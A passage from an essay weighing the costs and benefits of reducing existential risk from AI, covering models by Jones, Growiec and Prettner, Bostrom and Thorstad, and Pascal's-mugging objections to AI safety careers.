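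Many citizens would pay something to give humanity a better chance of surviving, even if they expected no benefit themselves. Shulman and Thornley call this altruistic willingness to pay, and they want governments to include it in cost-benefit tests and fund every measure that passes. Longtermists can try to raise the amount by persuading their fellow citizens to care more. But the amount depends on what citizens are willing to give up, so it can't grow without limit as the imagined future gets bigger.

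Shulman and Thornley believe that such a policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. That seems plausible if cheap measures can achieve most of the possible reduction. It would be wrong if the biggest reductions required very expensive measures, and a decades-long halt to AI development might be one of those.

### Gambling on growth

The official who asks how much to pay for safety could also ask how much danger to accept for the sake of wealth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked through this second question, and the answer depends heavily on whether utility has an upper limit. He used a standard family of utility functions:

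u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

Here *c* is how much a person consumes, as a multiple of what the average American consumes today. The parameter γ (gamma) determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. Jones chose ū to fit the value of a statistical life. If a 40-year-old's remaining 40 years are worth $10 million, each year is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. With that figure the functions become:

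- γ = 1: u = 6 + log c, which has no upper limit.
- γ = 2: u = 7 − 1/c, which never reaches 7.
- γ = 3: u = 6.5 − 1/(2c²), which never reaches 6.5.

All three give a utility of 6 today. If γ is 2, even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better.

Jones then imagined an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance, a figure he made up for illustration, of killing everyone in each year of use. Society should keep the AI running until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption (10% divided by 1%). A year of life starts out worth 6 years of consumption, and this value rises as people get richer because staying alive then matters more to them relative to money.

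With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c. It reaches 10, the point at which society should switch the AI off, when consumption is e⁴, or about 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years, and the chance that everyone dies along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. If γ is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%.

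The number of people cancels out of this calculation, as it did when Bostrom compared speed with safety, because everyone who might get richer might also die. The result still depends on the annual risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5, which is already below 6, so society should never switch the AI on under any of the three utility functions. With logarithmic utility, doubling the risk changes the best policy from 40 years of use to none.

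In a second model, Jones replaced the annual risk with a one-time risk when AI is adopted, and calculated the highest chance of extinction that society should accept. He considered two possible benefits, 10% growth or a "singularity" with immediate infinite consumption, each with or without medical advances that double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
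|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption raises utility from 6 to 7, so if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, society could accept a one-in-seven (14%) existential risk. But consumption would have grown by 2% a year anyway, and on Jones's assumptions that halves the acceptable risk, giving the 7.1% figure.

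With exactly logarithmic utility, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones found this unappealing. It has the same structure as Pascal's wager, in which an unlimited reward makes the probabilities irrelevant. Someone who wants to build AI quickly because it could bring limitless wealth may be relying on unbounded utility just as much as Pascal does in Bostrom's story when he gives up his wallet. Bounding utility does little to reduce the risk society should accept if the bound is very high. When γ is 1.01, utility can't exceed 106, but that is nearly 18 times today's level, and society should still accept a 93% chance of extinction.

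Longer lives change the results most for the bounded utility functions. Extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but an extra year of life directly offsets a year that extinction might take away. So when γ is 2, the acceptable risk rises from about 5% to 29% if AI also doubles life expectancy.

Jones's planner in this second model also counts people who haven't been born yet, and giving them more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones lowered the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ at 2 fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI didn't lengthen lives, but rose from 30% to 91% if it did. The model holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster permanently, and at a low discount rate the additional people dominate the calculation. Total utility across all people has no limit here, even though each person's utility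 is bounded.

### Spending on safety

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumed that someone will develop the technology and asked how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should pay up to $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death. That is more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000, but the spending protects all of a person's remaining years. Spread over two decades, it is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. Jones compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he didn't claim they had chosen the right amount.

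The $100,000 is an upper limit because it assumes the money removes the whole risk. Jones's full model assumes that the danger arrives in ten years, that half of the 1% risk will remain whatever anyone spends, and that spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. In the March 2025 draft, he calculated that society should spend 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. He then ran ten million simulations with other assumptions, none of which gave any value to future generations. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in a third of the simulations, typically because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

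The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with other numbers in the draft. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about 1.6 years' GDP. Jones estimates that removing the 1% risk entirely would be worth only 1.2 years' GDP, because the danger is ten years away and people will have less of their lives left by then. Removing a third of it would be worth 0.4 years' GDP, a quarter of the cost. His equations seem to express the value of life in years of income but spending in ten-year periods, which would make safety look ten times cheaper than it is.

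With this correction, society should spend nothing on safety at a baseline risk of 1%, if Jones's other assumptions hold. Spending becomes worthwhile at a baseline of about 2.4%, and at 5% the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. His conclusion that society should spend a lot may therefore still hold, but it requires a higher baseline than he assumed or more effective spending. Counting one future generation as large as the present one would also support his conclusion. In his calibration, that triples the value of survival, which lowers the threshold from 2.4% to 0.8%.

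### A tiny risk and a huge sacrifice

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached more drastic conclusions. They considered a benevolent planner who looks after humanity indefinitely but discounts later years, so their argument isn't confined to people now alive. In their main example, AI takes over the economy, growth accelerates to 30% a year, and the discount rate is 3%. If utility is logarithmic, the planner should accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction in exchange for this growth. The maximum falls to 0.28% if γ is 1.5 and about 0.001% if γ is 2.

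Those last two figures are far below Jones's, mainly because they are based on a much higher value for a year of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level, at which life is no better than death, and they seem to set that level extremely low. Their results imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption when γ is 1.5, whereas Jones used six years. Putting six into their formula raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% figure is therefore weak evidence for extreme caution, unless you think people would give up centuries of income for one more year of life.

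Growiec and Prettner also used logarithmic utility to calculate how much consumption the planner should give up to remove the danger entirely. They found that avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of all consumption, every year, for ever. They then considered an annual risk of extinction that grows as people consume more but never exceeds one in a million. They report that the planner should still give up about 1% of consumption a year in the main example, and 86% if growth is 40% and the discount rate is 0.2%.

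These percentages also seem to be mistaken, because they fit a maximum risk of one in 100,000. With one in a million, the same formulas give about 0.1% and 18%. But 18% of all consumption, forever, is still a very high price. An American who values life at $10 million should pay only about $10 a year, roughly 0.02% of average consumption, to avoid an annual one-in-a-million chance of death.

The difference comes from the distant future. At a discount rate of 0.2%, what happens in 500 years still matters a lot, and after 500 years of 40% growth people would consume about 10⁸⁷ times as much as they do now. Logarithmic utility grows far more slowly than consumption, but it has no upper limit, so a year of life worth about 11 units at the start is worth about 210 by then. Giving up 18% of consumption lowers utility by only 0.2 units a year, however rich people are. The planner therefore accepts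 a small annual loss of utility to protect years of life that keep growing in value. Here a tiny probability justifies a large sacrifice of consumption because of extreme outcomes, which nobody now alive would live to enjoy.

### How long to wait for superintelligence

Bostrom's argument from the settlement of galaxies favoured enormous delays if they made humanity safer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, went back to the question of speed and counted only people who already exist. He began with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumed, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds a person would live for about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy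 when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%.

This threshold depends on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. If it added only 20, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The threshold also depends on valuing the thousandth year of a life as much as the fiftieth. On a bounded scale where *n* years are worth *n*/(*n* + 40), 1,400 more years of life are worth less than twice as much as 40, and the threshold is 49%, which is still far more risk than most advocates of faster AI development would acknowledge.

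Few people want to wait for ever, so Bostrom's more interesting results are about how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. During the wait, people die of other causes. In a simple example, a constant 2.5% of people die each year, which gives everyone 40 more years on average, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. If the risk is now 50%, another year of research raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%, which easily outweighs the deaths. At a risk of 20%, another year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, which only just makes up for the deaths. The risk takes about nine years to fall from 50% to 20%, and after that people now alive should want to launch the AI.

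Bostrom's own results follow the same pattern. When the initial risk is low, the best policy is usually to launch as soon as possible. The best delay grows as the risk rises, but in most cases it stays below ten years. It is longest when safety research progresses at an intermediate rate, because very fast progress soon removes the danger and very slow progress leaves little to wait for. If the risk is extremely high and research does nothing to lower it, the best policy is never to launch.

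Discounting future years lengthens the delay because it reduces the value of a very long life. A better quality of life after the launch shortens the delay, but this effect levels off. Making that life 10,000 times better has little more effect than making it a few times better, because the main concern is already to live long enough to reach it. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

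The results depend heavily on how many people die during the wait. Bostrom mentions that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, people in the example above should wait until the risk has fallen to about 7% instead of 20%, although the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged.

When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the numbers, and said that anyone judging the best timeline would have to consider other important factors. One is that people now alive care about more than how long they live. Many want their grandchildren to have children, or want humanity to continue after them, and would accept a shorter life for it. Still, anyone who defends caution about AI only by appealing to the lifespans of people now alive has to answer the paper's argument.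 They could deny that superintelligence would lengthen lives so much, or argue that the risk is very high and that research is lowering it fast enough to justify the wait.

### Where cost-benefit analysis stops

Safety research doesn't require the same sacrifice as a delay, and counting only present lives strongly supports funding it. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. If a life is valued at $10 million, the United States alone should have been willing to pay that much to lower the risk of extinction by one in 68 million. It's hard to believe that serious work on a danger of even 1% would achieve less, unless the work is useless or makes things worse.

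The case weakens as the assumed baseline risk falls, because people can usually estimate the proportion of the risk that a programme would remove, not the absolute reduction. If a programme removes a hundredth of the risk, the most the United States should pay for it is $3.4 trillion at a baseline of 10%, $34 billion at 0.1%, and $34 million at one in a million. A sceptic who puts the baseline at one in a million can accept every step of the cost-benefit argument and still reject nearly every current proposal.

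The argument also does not justify spending very large sums on very small reductions in risk. Bostrom's reduction of one in 100 million would save 80 present lives, which are worth $800 million even if every person in the world is valued at the American rate. A programme that achieved this for $100 billion would cost 125 times the value of those lives, so it would fail the test unless officials also counted future generations.

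Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't make a programme the best use of the money. One that saves lives at $5 million each is worth its cost by American standards, but a donor still has to compare it with the vitamin programme, which would save more than a thousand times as many people for the same money.

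## Deciding which probability has to be small

Suppose an AI safety researcher believes there is a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe, a one-in-a-million chance that her career will prevent it, and a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity, if it survives, will fill the galaxy. A critic tells her that her reasons for doing the work depend on a tiny probability. The 20% baseline risk isn't tiny. The other two probabilities are, but they support different objections.

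If her chance of making the difference is too small to act on, she should do something else, but a government that could do far more might still have good reason to act. If the critic means the chance of a full galaxy, she can't use that outcome to show that her work matters more than everything else, but she can still count the people alive today. A tiny baseline risk would weaken her case most, because nobody can remove more risk than there is. If the baseline were one in a billion, all the world's governments together could lower it by at most one in a billion.

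### The reply that the risk is high

People accused of falling for a Pascal's mugging usually answer by pointing to the baseline risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) responded to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argued that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. For AI, he suggested the standard of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that might kill everyone.

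Price saw that a mugger could exploit this. If a risk of one in 10 million is too much, anyone can block a new technology by claiming that it might end the world. He thought this was a reasonable point, and said that in practice we'd have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he didn't think it mattered for AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are "very far from tiny".

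*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives the same reply with figures. Its author asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade, and they said 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%. The author's guess was about 1%, roughly the share of people with red hair. Two readers still objected. One wrote that the tiny probability is the chance that the future will contain septillions of people. The other, who works in AI safety, wrote that the risk may be substantial but a typical person's influence on it is vanishingly small.

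Price's reply works well for his own example. NASA could have removed the whole risk by cancelling the launch, so the chance that cancelling would prevent a disaster was the same as the chance of a disaster if the launch went ahead. The same is true for a company that is the only one able to build a dangerous AI. But if a rival would build it six months later, the company removes much less risk by holding back. And someone who works for neither company learns very little about their own influence from a baseline risk of 20%.

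Some critics are attacking people who already put the baseline very high. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Cohen applies the comparison to those who claim that AI will inevitably bring about armageddon, so he almost certainly knows that they think it likely.

### God's coin

In April 2026, Thornley used a story to show what is wrong with the reply. At the end of time, God will toss a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads if you give him your wallet. You think there is a 1-in-a-bajillion chance he can, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fates of 10 bajillion people. When you say this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be one because the probability of hell is 50%.

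That wouldn't persuade anyone to pay. The coin would land heads half the time anyway, so handing over your wallet lowers the chance of hell by half a bajillionth. Multiplied by 10 bajillion people, that saves five people on average, compared with ten if hell had been certain. The high baseline chance of hell and God's involvement have almost nothing to do with why the offer has a high expected value. One reader suggested replacing the coin with an asteroid that has an even chance of hitting the Earth, and the offer would be just as bad.

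Thornley, however, doesn't think that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging. He argues that the outcome is still undecided, and that you are at most about four degrees of separation from the presidents and chief executives who will shape it. Because you can influence them through the people in between, he thinks your chance of averting a catastrophe is far higher than the tiny probability in a Pascal's mugging.

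A reader asked what he thought the chance was, and how high it would have to be to justify a whole career instead of a simple precaution like wearing a seat belt. Being four degrees of separation from a president doesn't answer either question, because almost everyone is about that close and most people have never changed a president's mind. If each of the four people has a 1-in-10 chance of acting on what they're told, and the last has a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe, your chance of preventing it is one in a million. If each has a 1-in-100 chance of acting, your chance is one in 10 billion.

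Another reader accused Thornley of attacking a straw man, because the reader's acquaintances who didn't give to AI safety already doubted that they could improve the outcome. Thornley agreed that this is the right thing to doubt. He also accepted that anyone entering the field should consider the chance of causing a catastrophe as well as the chance of averting one.

Thornley criticized the reply that AI safety can't be a mugging because the risk is high. The best defence came from a reader who said that this reply usually answers a different question, often about what society or the US government should do. In that case, the reader said, people take it for granted that strong action could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley agreed that this assumption is safe enough to leave unstated when the subject is a government, but he had mostly heard the reply given to individuals worried about their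 own careers. For them, the reply assumes that if the risk is high, one person can probably avert it, which is much too doubtful to leave unstated.

Suppose the baseline risk is 20% and a new law would remove a tenth of it. A government that passes the law lowers the risk by two percentage points. If companies abroad build the same systems anyway and undo nine-tenths of the benefit, the reduction is still 0.2 points, or 1 in 500. One can argue that the law would cost too much, but 1 in 500 is far higher than the odds in Pascal's mugging. A citizen who writes to a legislator in support of the law has a much smaller chance of averting a catastrophe.

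### Adding up small contributions

Another reader's reply to Thornley also defends the citizen. If you could accept the stranger's offer a huge number of times, and the tiny contributions added up to a large change in the odds, you should obviously accept every offer. Following a rule of refusing each offer because its probability was too small would leave everyone facing hell, when you could have prevented it through a sacrifice worth making.

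With more realistic numbers, suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety and together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, an average of one in a million each. In expectation, they save 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, or 8,000 each. If all 10,000 had stayed away because they thought one in a million was too small to bother with, those 80 million expected lives would have been lost.

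The same thing happens within a single life. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* estimates that a British pedestrian who crosses a road without looking has about an 8 in a million chance of injury. You could dismiss that risk each time, but if you crossed one road a day without looking for 80 years, your chance of injury would be about one in five. This is also awkward for anyone who wants to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, since whether the risk falls below it depends on whether they consider one crossing or a lifetime of them.

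Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging" and came to regret it, judges an effort by its overall chance of success, because in any large project that either succeeds or fails, each additional dollar has only a tiny chance of deciding the outcome. In his view, that isn't Pascalian unless the whole project's chance of success is tiny.

Showing that the group should act doesn't quite show that one more person should join it. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* pointed out that 500 people probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have. The next person therefore adds less than the average. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* has a simple model of this, in which a "microdoom" is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The model assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20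 percentage points, and that the reduction grows with the logarithm of the number of people. With 350 people in the field, one more career averts 49 microdooms. The same formula can be applied to larger fields:

| People in the field | Average microdooms averted per person | Microdooms averted by one more person |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 291 | 49 |
| 1,100 | 111 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 0.17 |

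If the 10,000 people who lower the risk by one percentage point follow the same curve, the next person to join lowers it by about one in nine million, which saves about 870 present lives. If a career costs $10 million, that is about $11,500 per life, compared with $1,250 for the average member of the group. The vitamin programme, at $3,500, falls between the two. A donor who counts only present lives could therefore think the field is worthwhile overall and still have good reason not to fund its next researcher.

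Nobody has measured the baseline risk that these models divide among researchers. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* calls its own models "extremely naive and simple" and assumes a baseline above 20%. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a student's 2026 attempt at a more sceptical estimate, used a baseline of 0.75%, a field of about 1,100 people, and a guess that each doubling of research effort removes 5% of the risk. The results imply that a short career has a chance of a few in a hundred million of preventing a catastrophe. One of the forecasters credited with the 0.75% then pointed out that their group's estimate was 25%. Because each researcher in the model removes a proportion of the risk, correcting the mistake makes the chance about 33 times larger, or roughly one in a million. The baseline therefore matters to an individual's chance of preventing a catastrophe,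 but only if the field can remove a decent fraction of the risk. The student warned that other inputs were probably wrong too.

### The comparison with voting

Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, compared work on existential risk to political campaigning. He put a volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People may doubt that the candidates differ enough to justify the effort, but he had never heard anyone dismiss campaigning merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff. He guessed that a talented person who spent a lifetime trying to avert a global catastrophe would have a chance of success only ten or a hundred times smaller. That is between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1 billion, well below the 1 in 17,000 for each researcher in his 2015 example.

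Voters face similar odds. According to *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, the chance of casting the decisive vote is between 1/N and 10/N in an election with N voters, so with 10 million voters it is at most about one in a million. Airline pilots practise for engine failures, which happen about once in 400,000 flight hours, and astronomers watch for planet-killing asteroids, though the chance of a collision in any century is one in a million or less. We generally think these people are prudent. Whether they spend too much on safety is an ordinary question about costs and benefits.

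The comparison with voting shows that a one-in-a-million chance can be worth acting on, but not that AI safety work offers such a chance. Statisticians can use polls and past results to estimate how often a single vote decides an election, whereas there is no record of AI catastrophes that researchers averted. One commenter thought this difference matters more than the size of the probability. A well-supported chance of one in a trillion wouldn't be Pascalian, but a number someone has more or less made up could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

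An election also has to produce a winner, so voters as a group are certain to decide something, whereas AI safety researchers might all fail together. Many people vote out of duty or loyalty without thinking about their chance of deciding the result, so their voting is weak evidence that they accept gambles at such odds.

Voting also takes little time. One forum user, who thought that a typical AI safety career lowers the risk by perhaps 50 in a million, was content to vote but considered it Pascalian to spend a career on such a chance. Another replied that 50 in a million is 1 in 20,000, and that people wouldn't normally call it Pascalian to enter a lottery with those odds if the prize was big enough to give a positive expected return. That comparison is convincing for a ticket that costs a few dollars, but less so for a career that takes 40 years.

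Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, compares two gambles with equally small probabilities. In one, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children in exchange for the same change, but only if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek would refuse the man and pay the warlord. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but it fits what we believe about the weather, while the magic would require us to abandon our understanding of the world. He concludes that we may ignore an outcome if it could happen only under theories that we scarcely believe.

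On this view, a researcher's one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe is not an objection in itself. The critic has to claim that the theories on which AI causes a catastrophe, or on which research prevents one, are outlandish. A high baseline risk is then relevant after all, because someone who puts the risk at 10% must give serious credence to some theory on which the catastrophe happens. But the theories on which research prevents it could still be outlandish. In Thornley's story, for example, hell is a serious possibility, while the stranger's power over the coin is outlandish.

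### The mugger in the pub

Balfour's mugger sits down beside Pascal's descendant in a pub and hands him papers on existential risk and the long-term future by Bostrom, Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead. Pascal accepts from these papers that the Earth could support about a billion people at a time for a billion years, or ten quadrillion lives. The mugger then tells him that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will end humanity. He says the brewery that makes Pascal's ale also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to keep the electricity on at its vaccine plant, so Pascal can save the world by buying him a pint.

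Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. If the plague is real, he thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the rest of the story is true. The expected benefit of the pint is

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives.

Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out before the billion years are up, and puts the chance of that at 99%. This still leaves a tenth of a life, so he buys the drink. (The mugger calls it 200 days of life, but at his own figure of 20,000 days per life it would be 2,000.)

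The mugger is exploiting Pascal's one-in-a-quadrillion chance of making the difference. He doesn't need the enormous future to be improbable, since Pascal gives it a 1% chance even after his objection. It also doesn't matter whether the risk of extinction from all causes this century is 1% or 50%. The papers on existential risk support only the figure of ten quadrillion lives. They contain no evidence about the plague or the brewery, and Pascal has invented both probabilities he multiplies by that figure.

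If Pascal counted only the 8 billion people now alive, the pint would save an expected eight millionths of a life, at £250,000 per life. Giving the £2 to the vitamin programme would do roughly a hundred times as much good. But an American regulator who values a life at $10 million would still consider the pint a bargain, so leaving out future people doesn't entirely protect Pascal from small requests. He should probably have considered the story much less likely.

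The pint and a career in AI safety also differ in how contributions add up. If 10,000 customers each bought the mugger a pint, the chance of saving humanity would hardly change, because one pint was supposed to be enough, and that chance could never exceed the one-in-a-billion chance that the plague exists. The 10,000 researchers are in a better position if their work adds up to a percentage point, and a critic who denies that it does should say so.

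Balfour's mugger has a second trick. He tells Pascal that every action carries some risk of destroying humanity. Driving to one grocery shop, for example, could lead to a collision with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop has bright orange packaging, which might put some future leader in a rash mood. The mugger agrees that one can make up such stories about anything, but says that the two risks won't be exactly equal. If they differ by one in a hundred trillion and ten quadrillion lives are at stake, choosing the safer shop saves 100 lives in expectation, which matters far more than the price of groceries.

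No grocery shop will ever have more than a minute effect on humanity's survival, however many people shop there, so someone who asks what a whole group could achieve has a reason to ignore the mugger. Pascal can't use that reason, because he has committed himself to maximizing expected value with an unbounded utility function.

### The chance of an enormous future

Balfour's Pascal gives humanity only a 1% chance of lasting the full billion years, but an argument can rely on a far less likely future. Suppose that humanity, if it survives, has a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the galaxy with 10³⁰ lives. The expected number of future lives given survival is then at least 10²¹, and nearly all of them come from that unlikely possibility. A government that lowers the risk of extinction by a whole percentage point saves at least 10¹⁹ lives in expectation, but the chance that its policy both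 prevents extinction and leads to a full galaxy is one in 100 billion. A critic can object to relying on such a small chance while agreeing that the baseline risk is high and that the government has the power to reduce it.

The reader who raised this objection to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* was only partly right to add that a high risk of extinction strengthens it by making the enormous future even less likely. The value of preventing an AI catastrophe depends on how likely the enormous future is if the catastrophe doesn't happen. A 50% risk from AI doesn't lower that probability, but the risks that remain afterwards do, which is why Balfour's Pascal was right to ask about later extinctions.

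Part of the researcher's case survives this objection. With a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, she still saves 8,000 present lives on average, and she can count future lives too without assuming a very improbable future. If humanity has an even chance of lasting another 10,000 years with 10 billion people in each century, the expected number of future lives is at least 500 billion, over 60 times the number of people now alive. She needs to count lives across the galaxy only if her work has to be worth more than this shorter future would make it.

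## Checking where the enormous numbers come from

Estimates of how many people could live in the future come from multiplying a few factors, and you can check each one separately. Tarsney gets 10¹⁷ lives by multiplying 10 billion people per century by 10 million centuries. That is a billion years, roughly how long the Earth will stay habitable. Bostrom's conservative figure of 10¹⁶ assumes the same duration but only a billion people at a time, each living for 100 years.

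Bostrom estimated how many people could live in space by starting with the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, about 10¹³. If an average star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. This assumes that our descendants can reach all those stars and build homes around them, even those with no habitable planet.

Bostrom then replaced the people with computer simulations. A planet-sized computer powered by a star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, if engineers could build it atom by atom. He estimated that a human brain performs at most 10¹⁷ operations per second, and thought that simulating its surroundings would take little more. Each star could therefore power 10²⁵ simulated minds, and all the stars in the supercluster could power 10³⁸.

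| Future lasting a billion years | Lives per century | Total lives | Main assumption added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion people on Earth | 10⁹ | 10¹⁶ | Nothing wipes humanity out |
| 10 billion people on Earth | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁷ | The population stays above today's level |
| Biological people around 10¹³ stars | 10²³ | 10³⁰ | People settle the whole supercluster |
| Digital people around 10¹³ stars | 10³⁸ | 10⁴⁵ | Simulated lives are as valuable as ours |

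The last step multiplies the total by 10¹⁵ and is justified only if a computer program can be happy. Someone who doubts that should reject the step even if the computers worked exactly as Bostrom imagined. He was more cautious about some other assumptions. He didn't rely on a published estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century because it depended on a civilization being able to use all the energy now going to waste, and no known technology comes close to that. He also left out the rest of the universe, partly because other civilizations might already have settled it.

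### If every century is as dangerous as this one

All these totals assume that humanity avoids every later catastrophe as well as the next one. Someone who puts the risk of extinction this century at 20% should also consider the risk in later centuries. If it stays at 20% per century, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is about one in five billion.

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, used this problem to argue that a high present risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, because a dangerous world probably doesn't have a long future to save. His argument challenges people who think the present risk is very high, since they usually believe that this strengthens the case.

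The simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, which Thorstad took from Toby Ord, gives every century that humanity survives the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a 20% risk, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999.

Suppose you can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival secures this century, worth *v*, and a future with the same prospects as before, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Those add up to *v*/*r*, so the expected gain is

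fr × v/r = fv.

The gain from a 10% cut in risk doesn't depend on the level of risk, *r*. If *r* is 20%, the cut lowers the risk by two percentage points and surviving the century is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.1*v*, or a tenth of a century's value. If *r* is 2%, the cut lowers the risk by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50*v*, so the gain is again 0.1*v*.

If 10 billion people live in each century, a tenth of a century is still a billion lives. Saving that many through the vitamin programme would cost $3.5 trillion, if it could expand that far. So under Thorstad's result, there is still a strong case for anything that could cut the risk by a tenth at a reasonable price. The result weakens arguments for very small cuts much more. An action that removes a trillionth of this century's risk is worth a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad thought that lifting several people out of poverty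 might do more good.

The pessimist's case for reducing risk gets weaker if an action lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Taking 0.1 points off a 0.2% risk gains half of one century's value, while taking the same amount off a 20% risk gains only a two-hundredth.

An advocate might object that later centuries will be better or more populous than this one. Thorstad calculated the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the value of a century grows with time:

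| How the value of a century grows | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| In proportion to time | 0.5v | 5v | 500v |
| With the square of time | 4.5v | 495v | 5 million v |
| With the cube of time | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 billion v |

The bottom row fits a civilization that spreads through space in all directions at a constant speed. That growth makes the future enormously valuable if the risk is low, but if the risk is 20%, humanity will probably die out before spreading very far. Thorstad also pointed out that the expansion would have to begin soon to make much difference.

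Imagining an action with permanent effects doesn't help much either. If the risk started at 20% per century, lowering it by 10% in every future century, to 18%, would gain only five-ninths of *v*.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) used similar reasoning to criticize particular estimates, including Bostrom's claim about the value of reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸). If the risk is the same in every century, it must be about two in a million or less per century for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years. Starting from a risk of 20% per century, Bostrom's apparently tiny reduction would therefore require cutting the risk in each century by a factor of about 100,000.

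But this criticism depends on the risk staying constant from century to century. If later centuries are very safe, lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ raises the chance of a billion-year future by nearly as much, and Bostrom's arithmetic is fine.

Thorstad's second criticism was of the biotechnology estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that if a biological catastrophe didn't kill everyone, the population would stay at 10 billion for the next million years. But people saved from an engineered virus might still die in a nuclear war, or in another disaster a century later. When Thorstad included a total risk of 20% a century, the cost of saving a year of life in one of their models rose from $18–$50 to $7,100–$20,000. If the programme reduced the risk only in this century, the cost rose to $35,000–$100,000. He estimated that the best health charities can add a year of life for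 about $100.

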